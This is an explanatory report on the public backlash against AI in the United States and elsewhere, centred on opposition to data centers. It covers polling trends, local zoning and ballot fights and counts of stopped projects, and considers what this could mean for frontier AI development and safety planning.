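# Public backlash against AI and what it could change for frontier development

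## What is a backlash against AI, and why does it matter to safety planning?

A backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is a turn in public opinion against the technology or its makers that also produces organised action, such as protests, votes or lawsuits. The United States has had one since 2025. People there are angriest about data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings where companies train and run AI systems. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by a team of survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, links this anger to the Democratic Party's win in the November 2026 elections. Other countries have seen something similar. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, list protests in India, Britain and France, a temporary halt to data center construction in Thailand, and activists who threw acid-filled balloons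 at a building site in Amsterdam.

Some political scientists use "backlash" only for movements that want to return to an earlier state of affairs and break the usual rules of politics to get there. Using acid-filled balloons may fit that definition. Voting out a town council over a building permit does not, because it is ordinary politics, though the wider sense of the word covers both.

Frontier development is the training and testing of the most capable current AI systems by a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). People who work on AI safety try to prevent serious accidents, misuse or loss of control involving these systems, and they write plans for the years in which the systems become far more capable. Those plans depend on assumptions about what companies and governments will be able to do. Planners might assume, for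 example, that a developer can get all the computers it can pay for, or that politicians will leave AI to specialists. Both assumptions could prove wrong if the public turned sharply against AI.

### Opinion, opposition and effect

A poor opinion of AI, organised opposition to it, and a change in what companies can build are separate things, and each can occur without the next. The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* describes residents in nearly every state as angry about data centers and fighting them, many by attending county and city meetings. In Festus, Missouri, voters took the unusual step of removing every council member up for re-election who had voted for a nearby data center. The magazine cautions that not all angry voters will unite in that way. People can dislike data centers without attending a meeting or changing their vote. Organised action doesn't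 guarantee a result either. Opponents in Festus also filed a lawsuit, but when the magazine covered the story in May 2026, the facility was going ahead for the time being.

Opponents elsewhere have had more success. The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition or the developers ended in the first three months of 2026. A cancelled project doesn't necessarily mean lost computing capacity, because the developer may build in the next county or abroad, or rent space in someone else's building. This movement of a blocked activity to another place, owner or legal form is called displacement, and any estimate of a backlash's effect on frontier development has to subtract it.

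Much of the gap between opinion and action comes from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. In early September 2026, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters about the construction of data centers for AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% opposed it and 34% supported it, but that the issue was not a priority for most of these voters and came behind the economy and foreign policy.

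That ranking is only a rough guide, because researchers have no agreed way to measure salience, according to Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers. Surveys usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Critics object that the answers confuse how important an issue is with how badly people think things are going, and that some respondents name what they think others care about. Asking people how much each issue matters to them personally has a different flaw, because they can call every issue very important. Salience also changes quickly with events and personal experience. For example, a voter who ranks data centers tenth among national issues in September may rank them first in November if a developer has bought the field behind her house.

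Majority support is also not enough to change policy. Polls in the United States have long shown majority support for gun control, but legislation has kept failing against opposition from what Good Authority calls an "issue public", a small group that cares intensely, turns out reliably, gives money and votes on that one subject. For AI, it therefore matters which side cares more intensely, and on local data centers that looks like the opponents. According to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), 45% of respondents in one national survey would strongly oppose a facility near their home, while 4% of registered voters in a separate poll would strongly support one. The two surveys used different samples and wording, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a wide gap. There may be no similar gap on other AI questions, such as how a company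 should test a new model before release, where most people may have no strong view.

It is also often unclear what people are angry at. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that posters at anti-AI protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, and that vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. They argue that "AI" has no single referent and that much of the public reaction is a moral panic, meaning outrage far in excess of the actual harm. They think the heads of AI companies encourage this panic because talk of dangerous machines advertises how powerful their products are. Their point about the posters is easy to accept, but calling the reaction a panic assumes that the fear exceeds the harm, and critics like these disagree about that with researchers who think advanced AI could be catastrophic.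 Whoever is right, the vagueness matters for frontier development because the same anger could lead to limits on a data center's water use, a ban on chatbots in schools and a cap on the size of training runs, and only the cap aims at frontier development directly.

### What frontier development needs from the outside world

Frontier developers need much more from their neighbours than software companies used to, beginning with compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows around fivefold each year. It also estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years.

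That capacity is housed in data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes them as warehouses that are packed with specialised chips and draw as much power as small cities. It reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. A one-year moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers, can take up half or more of that time.

AI developers mostly do not own the data centres they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five leading developers uses, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Opposition to a particular site therefore affects the developer indirectly, through a cloud company that may have other sites and other customers. A developer that rents can move more easily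 than one that owns, but it has less say over whether the cloud company fights for a permit or gives up.

The availability of electricity determines where data centers are built. OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity in terms of power over several years, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares that last figure to the demand of roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Developers therefore compete with the public for electricity from the grid. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that homeowners who blame AI for their bills and AI companies that warn of losing a race with China are both talking about energy.

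Whether a shortage of new sites would slow frontier development depends on what the compute is used for. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A halt to new construction would therefore leave existing models in use and mainly affect the training of larger ones. But in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to serve customers. A developer short of capacity could protect its training runs by giving customers less, though it would lose revenue, so training would not necessarily fall in proportion to the sites lost.

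AI developers also rely largely on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of the largest developers' planned infrastructure at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. An investor who fears that a county will withdraw a permit can ask for a higher return or put the money elsewhere, so political risk could raise the cost of building long before any law forbids it. In August, before the elections, Epoch AI nevertheless judged from Anthropic's recent expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

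Developers also depend on a small number of people. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. He argues that a government that recruited them for a secret project would therefore struggle to hide their absence. Their scarcity also gives them leverage over their employers, so shame, fear or conviction among a few of them could matter more than it would in a large workforce. This dependence may not last. Barnett warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, restrictions that focus on human researchers will become much less effective, and resignations presumably would too.

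Developers also need legal permission to build data centers. New York's governor has ordered a one-year pause on new ones, the governor of Texas has frozen several projects until an audit, and more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned construction, according to figures from the research service Heatmap Pro cited by TechRadar. President Trump has publicly argued for building. These levels of government disagree, and a developer needs approval from whichever one controls the land, the water or the power line. None of these measures limits what a company may train in an existing data center.

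Chips are a partial exception to this exposure. A zoning fight in Missouri does not affect their supply, but governments can easily monitor it because a few factories make virtually all high-end chips.

### Transformative AI and the assumption of a familiar world

Safety planning extends beyond today's systems to transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser later conceded, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The definition concerns the size of the consequences, not how the system works. A chatbot with a billion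 users would not qualify if it left work, wealth and daily life largely unchanged.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or what the world will look like by then, so it is hard to say what anyone should do now. An action that helps in one possible future may do harm in another. To get around this problem, Karnofsky proposed "AI strategy nearcasting" in 2022, which means trying to answer the main strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's.

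Karnofsky had several reasons for assuming a world much like today's. Planners can start with an answer that fits present conditions, then ask how the future is likely to differ and how that changes the answer. The assumption also suits the cases that most need advance thought, because if transformative AI comes soon, the world will have had little time to change and people will have little time to react. Finally, planners who repeat the exercise every few years can see how their conclusions shift and perhaps learn from it, in a field with few other ways to learn from mistakes. Karnofsky granted that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards.

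In his own nearcast, he imagined a company, Magma, that believes it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can hold a system back for safety for 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing a less safe one first, either because it is ahead of its rivals or because they are about as cautious. In this scenario, voters, courts and county boards don't affect how long Magma can wait.

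The weak point is the assumption that if transformative AI arrives soon, it will arrive in a world similar to today's. That assumption works well for things that change slowly, such as constitutions, court systems, and the size of the electricity grid, but public mood can move much faster. In the Heatmap Pro polling, the share of registered voters who would strongly support a data center in their area fell from 13% to 4% in a year. Transformative AI could arrive in 2028, for example, in a country with the same institutions as today but quite different views on what those institutions should do about AI.

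Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts two routes to artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across the board. On the first, AI systems rapidly improve AI with little outward sign, and general intelligence arrives in a world much like ours, with largely the same decision-making institutions. On the second, AI speeds up the wider economy and becomes a far bigger political issue before general intelligence arrives, though it is unclear which AI issues will get attention. The United States does not fit neatly on either route, because AI has become a large political issue there through construction sites and electricity bills, without the economic transformation that was expected to come first. AI systems could still rapidly improve AI, but this would then happen under public scrutiny that is absent from the first route.

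It is hard to foresee what the public would demand if it paid attention to AI. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once some aspect of AI becomes highly salient, its politics turn volatile and follow wider grievances more than the merits of a policy. He predicts that voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and that support for regulation will rise and fall with the cost of living. Leicht has a stake in this prediction, since he wants experts to settle the delicate questions out of public view. But it fits the vagueness of the protest posters, and if he is right, planners who stop assuming the public is indifferent cannot simply assume it wants AI made safe. The public could even come to favor AI development. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI, together with public support, among the developments that could make restraint politically unachievable.

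If the public turns sharply against AI before transformative AI arrives, some of the assumptions in safety plans about what companies and governments can do could stop holding. A developer might fail to get the sites and power for its next system, however much it can pay. A company in Magma's position, which counts on being able to delay for a year at its own discretion, might find a legislature setting the length and terms of the delay. Political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up or delay to reduce the risks from AI, might become plentiful but focus on data centres' water use and noise. Assumptions about building data centres will probably fail first, because opponents can already fight construction through permits, ballots and lawsuits. How much the pressure then affects the training of the most capable systems depends a good deal on how easily companies can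 move their work elsewhere.

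## How far has public opinion turned against AI?

Most of the rise in Americans' worry about AI came before the backlash that began in 2025, according to the longest of the main survey series. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked US adults every year since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Respondents can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines results from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest figures come from Pew's survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026. All figures are percentages, and each party includes independents who lean towards it.

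| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned | Ages 18–29 more concerned | Ages 65+ more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 45 | 31 | 31 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 45 | 31 | 29 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 59 | 46 | 42 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 55 | 46 | 39 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 50 | 51 | 47 | 56 |
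| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 |

Concern in Pew's surveys rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also describes one sudden shift between 2022 and 2023 and little change afterwards. Pew's 2021 figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones because the question that year began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*), though Pew treats the results as one trend.

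The timing looks different in other series. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026, when Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults. The latest rise therefore returned opinion to about its 2023 level.

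Quinnipiac University (2026) found a sharper change when it telephoned 1,397 adults in March 2026 and asked whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in their day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" had risen from 44% to 55% since April 2025, while the share answering "more good" had fallen only from 38% to 34%. The share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase in "more harm" probably came from people who were previously undecided.

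Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling that found negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026. YouGov uses a panel that anyone can join, and Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. If the bias in YouGov's polls stayed constant, it would distort the percentages more than the size of the increase.

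The series may disagree partly because Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, which 37% and 52% of respondents respectively chose in 2026, while Quinnipiac makes people choose a side. If many ambivalent Americans now lean towards pessimism but still have mixed feelings, the change would show up in Quinnipiac's results but not in Pew's.

In all five random-sample surveys that Roser compared, more people were negative than positive about AI, whichever question pollsters asked. For the most recent, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. While 17% chose "extremely bad", only 2% chose "extremely good".

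### Which Americans have changed their minds

The national average for concern about AI in Pew's surveys has hardly changed since 2023 because the parties have moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, and in 2026 Democrats were clearly the more worried party for the first time. The shift came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% in three years, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties changed little.

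One likely reason is that people take cues from whoever holds power. President Trump supports rapid AI development, and all of the increase in Democrats' concern since 2023 came after the 2024 survey. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a similar shift in confidence in regulation. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Trump's return can't explain the whole change, because Republican concern seems to have started falling by 2024. But if party cues matter this much, some Democratic worry could fade under a Democratic president and some Republican worry could return.

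But neither party is enthusiastic. Only about one in ten people in each are more excited than concerned about AI, and Republicans split almost evenly in the October poll, where 51% called AI good for society and 47% called it bad. The parties differ more on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans described the risks as very serious in a September 18–21 poll.

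Opinion has shifted more among young adults, and both Gallup and Pew show this. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27%, 36% and then 47% in 2026. In Pew's, concern among under-30s has risen by 13 points since 2023, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12. Five years ago, older Americans were more worried than younger ones. In the October poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

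### Why use and dislike rise together

Americans have become more negative about AI while using it more. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults found that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. In that survey, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. Pew changed the wording of its chatbot question between 2024 and 2026, but Quinnipiac also found that the share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in one year.

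The people who use AI and the people who dislike it seem to overlap, even though half the country still does not use chatbots. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), and the youngest of them have turned most sharply against AI. Averages for an age group cannot prove that the same individuals both use AI and dislike it, but Pew also reports that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that this age group is as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as help it.

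The evidence mostly doesn't support the idea that people like AI less the more they learn about it. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) is consistent with the idea, since it shows that almost twice as many Americans had heard a lot about AI in 2026 as in 2022. But most comparisons between individuals are not. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Better-informed people were more optimistic in many other countries too, though they also tend to be younger, richer and more educated, which may account for some of their optimism. In the United States, Quinnipiac found that 47% of adults felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI in April 2025 and 45% did a year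 later, so greater knowledge can hardly explain the 11-point rise in pessimism over those months.

Disappointment with the products doesn't explain much either. In both of Quinnipiac's surveys, about one in five Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Pew found that 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so that 30% is a clear majority of users.

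A better explanation is that people benefit from AI individually but expect it to harm society. They are consistently more pessimistic about society than about themselves. In February, 23% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 31% for the worse, a far narrower gap than on its effect on society. In October, Americans split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them. Much of what worries them is outside their control as users. A bookkeeper who stops using ChatGPT does not make her job any safer, and may make it less safe if her colleagues keep using it. *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a compilation of polls by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, includes an Ipsos survey from March 2026. In that survey, 66% said AI development needs to slow down and 76% said people need to keep up with it. Those answers are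 compatible if people use AI partly because they feel they must.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI grew at about the same time as opinion of AI fell. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI development is led by people who do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. Only 5% thought its leaders do represent them. Among under-30s in Gallup's survey, the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Expectations of job losses rose over the same period. The timing doesn't prove that these trends caused the fall in opinion, because someone who comes to dislike AI for another reason may then think worse of the companies that make it.

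AI executives who spoke to Axios compared the technology's spread to the internet's and were surprised by the negative polling. These figures give companies little reason to expect hostility to fade as more people use their products. Use has grown for several years, most of all among young people, without making them friendlier toward AI.

### What people say they want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In Pew's February survey, 63% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, got almost the same result when it interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. By then, leaders of some frontier companies were also calling for a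 slowdown, but the similar figures suggest that their warnings had not changed many people's minds. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), its own September poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Large majorities also favour rules and testing. In a September 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. In the same survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI products for safety. In a January 2025 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 73% supported requiring companies to get a government board's approval before deploying advanced models. People also seem to want states to be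 able to regulate AI. In a November 2025 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, 57% opposed adding preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law, to a defence bill, while 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%.

Far fewer people support a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in October 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. When asked about "expert-level AI", 40% wanted to halt development until it is proven controllable and safe, and only 17% said nobody should ever develop it. Opposition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is presumably at least as high, because anyone who rejects expert-level AI would reject something stronger. Since most people who want a halt want it only until AI is proven safe,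 a company could overcome much of the opposition by persuading the public that its systems met that condition, whether or not they did.

The share of people who fear that AI could end humanity depends heavily on the question asked. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. People can worry about an outcome they think improbable, and the word "potentially" makes agreement easier, so Roser may overstate the result in taking it to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. When the October poll asked people to rate the risk itself, 33% called human extinction a high risk, fewer than for any other danger listed. A third of adults is still a large share for such an extreme outcome. The figure was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans.

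It is hard to tell how much support for slowing AI development would remain if people had to give something up for it. The Gallup question includes one drawback, slower development, but most respondents already think AI is developing too fast and may see a slowdown as a benefit. Few polls ask whether people would accept higher prices, later medical advances or a Chinese lead in return for safety. In a July 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute poll that did raise international competition, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the wording favored the careful approach by describing it as a way to prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents worried about China also had a reason to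 choose it.

The AP-NORC poll used a more neutral question, about how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. But respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them. A better test would ask a random half of respondents about slowing AI and ask the other half the same question with the words "even if China gets ahead" added.

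Neither party is clearly more trusted to carry out any of this. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. That leaves room for a politician in either party to take up the issue, but people who want strict rules may also doubt any rules the government writes.

### Other countries

American opinion is on the worried side of a mixed picture, according to Pew's survey of 37 countries, which ran mostly from February to May 2026. In the median country, 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% felt both equally. Almost no country had more people who were mainly excited than mainly concerned, and Pew names only Israel as an exception. *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts median concern at 40% in high-income countries and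 31% in middle-income ones. Enthusiasm is about equally rare, at 14% and 13%. Many people in middle-income countries have mixed feelings or have not heard enough to answer.

In apparent contrast, Gallup found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Differences in the countries surveyed may explain part of the contrast, but differences in the questions probably matter more. Someone can feel good about AI overall and still be more concerned than excited about its spread through daily life. Ipsos likewise found that about as many people worldwide say AI products excite them as say the products make them nervous, and that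 they are often the same people.

Some other rich countries seem to be following the United States in becoming more concerned about AI. Pew found that concern rose within a year by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia. Young people account for much of the Swedish change. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that concern among under-35s there rose from 24% to 45%. Worldwide, though, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks grew from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Ipsos data in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. People can also expect harm from AI without turning against it. South Koreans are among the most likely to predict that AI will eliminate jobs and widen inequality, yet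 61% are equally concerned and excited and another 21% are mainly excited.

China matters most for frontier development, because fear of a Chinese lead is a standard argument against slowing American companies down. The available polls show that the Chinese public is keen on AI but has reservations. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, while 79% said they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share of any Asia-Pacific market surveyed. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of adults online in China thought AI might replace their jobs, about the same share as in the United States.

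These Chinese figures deserve more caution than the American ones. Pew's most careful international comparison covers 37 countries but not China, so it offers no figure to compare them with. S&P Global surveyed only internet users, which leaves out people who are offline and probably poorer, older and more rural. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese figures for 2025 separately and may not have included them in its published reports, which makes them harder to check. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. High enthusiasm in China is still plausible, since Ipsos found 74% of people excited about AI in South Korea, where they can criticise the government freely. But the surveys cannot show how much discontent Chinese people keep to themselves, or whether voicing it would put any pressure on Chinese developers.

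## Why are data centers the main target, and how many projects have been stopped?

Americans have turned against data centers much faster than against AI itself. Heatmap Pro has asked registered voters four times whether they would support or oppose a new data center near their home. In August 2025, about 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that the August 2026 poll reached 2,045 voters by text message, and that more than six in ten of them would strongly oppose a facility. Opposition exceeded support by 43 points among Republicans and 75 points among Democrats. Over roughly the same year, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose two points.

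Other pollsters mostly agree. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March 2026, 48% of them strongly. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to one has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found 65% opposed.

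A few polls give much lower figures. In a July poll by Politico and Public First, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Donald Trump's opposed data centers within three miles of their homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. A Milltown poll reported by KFGO found slightly more support (38%) than opposition (34%), with over a quarter of respondents on neither side. The level depends on the wording and on how easily people can decline to choose. Surveys that repeat one question are better evidence of change. Support has fallen steeply in both the Politico and Heatmap series, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows opposition growing from 49% to 61% between early spring and early summer, although a quarter of people chose the question's neutral option.

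Few opponents seem to have direct experience of data centers. In the Milltown poll, only 8% of them knew of one near their home. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes residents who organised after hearing rumours of a project, and notes that developers have moved from places used to data centers, such as Northern Virginia, into rural areas that have had few of them. Some developers say that outsiders fund the protests. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that the money comes from Chinese entities, but experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence of this.

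People also target data centers because they can influence whether they get built. A company can train a new model without outside permission, but to put up a 200-acre building it needs approval from officials who hold public hearings and stand for election.

### Where residents can stop a project

The process usually starts with land. If local zoning doesn't allow a data center on a site, the developer has to ask a council or county board to rezone it, and residents can speak against the request. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its rezoning application for a 190-acre, 250-megawatt campus after protests and petitions. The company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction. Officials can also remove data centers from the list of permitted uses. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 people came to a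 meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. The city council voted unanimously to strike data centers from the plan for the site, less than two weeks after the public learned of the project.

Some places let developers build data centers "by right", meaning without a discretionary vote. Opponents there have to change the rules first, as they did in Loudoun County, Virginia, which ended by-right approval in 2025. Even where zoning allows a data center, the developer needs permits, some from state environmental agencies, so a governor can hold up projects in towns that want them.

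Electricity gives residents less direct control. A utility has to connect the building, often with new lines and substations, and residents can press regulators over who pays for them. In July 2026 a US House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades. Such a rule would make some sites too expensive without forbidding any. Ending tax breaks works the same way. Many states exempt servers from sales tax, and Georgia estimates that its tax breaks for data centers cost it $2.5 billion in one year. Nearly 75% of Oregon voters oppose such breaks (VanderHart, 2026).

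Residents can also vote on data centers. In November 2026, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local measures, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. But a vote doesn't always bind the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

Removing the officials who approve projects has sometimes worked better. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). The new board cancelled the project the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters replaced every council member who had backed an Amazon data center, though they had to wait for the next regular election.

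Developers can sue municipalities that reject their projects. The threat matters most in small towns, which may not be able to afford a long case against a large company. Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, has introduced a bill to protect municipalities from such suits in federal court.

### Amazon's campus in Loudoun County

Loudoun County has about 233 data center buildings and was supposedly the one place in America that would always accept more. In 2026 Amazon bought a former George Washington University campus there for $427 million. Juli Briskman, a member of the county's Board of Supervisors, said Amazon paid roughly four times the assessed value because the zoning made it reasonable to expect data centers there. In late July Amazon filed a site plan for four two-story buildings with more than 800,000 square feet.

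Briskman promised to fight the plan at every step, and many residents opposed it. By September, board chair Phyllis Randall was meeting with Amazon because the two sides disagreed about what the law allowed on the land. They announced a settlement in October. Amazon agreed never to build data centers on the 122-acre campus and not to sue. It will devote most of the land to housing and mixed-use development, give the county 25 acres for an arts and recreation center, and pay $5 million into a housing fund. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), a sardonic commentary that draws on reporting by the Washington Post and others, values the land and cash at about $70 million.

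Amazon withdrew this project without a court ruling or formal vote against it. The company believed it had a legal case and could have afforded to pursue it, but chose to avoid the cost of litigation. The county gave up revenue from the project, but the data center industry paid it about $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026, about 39% of its budget. That income may have made it easier to turn down one more project. Poorer counties would find it harder to refuse, and Amazon can still propose the same buildings in one of them.

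### How many projects have been stopped

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which sells research to AI and technology companies. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026. It also found that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in those three months, across 49 states. The total of 75 includes projects that were only delayed, though news stories often describe them all as stopped, and The Week counted them as ended.

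The next quarter, from April to June, was quieter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 843 opposition groups and 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion. Those projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

Exponent's review of Data Center Watch's first report, from 2025, found several problems with this kind of count. The report listed $18 billion of projects as "blocked" and $46 billion as "delayed", so blocked projects made up just over a quarter of the total value. Many of the delays came from permitting or regulatory changes, which the report didn't always attribute to opponents. Several large projects listed as blocked had faced no local opposition, and their developers had withdrawn them and proposed similar ones nearby. Data Center Watch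 may have tightened its methods since, but its later headline totals still combine blocked and delayed projects. It also sells its detailed reports to customers worried about political risk, which gives it some reason to prefer a broad definition.

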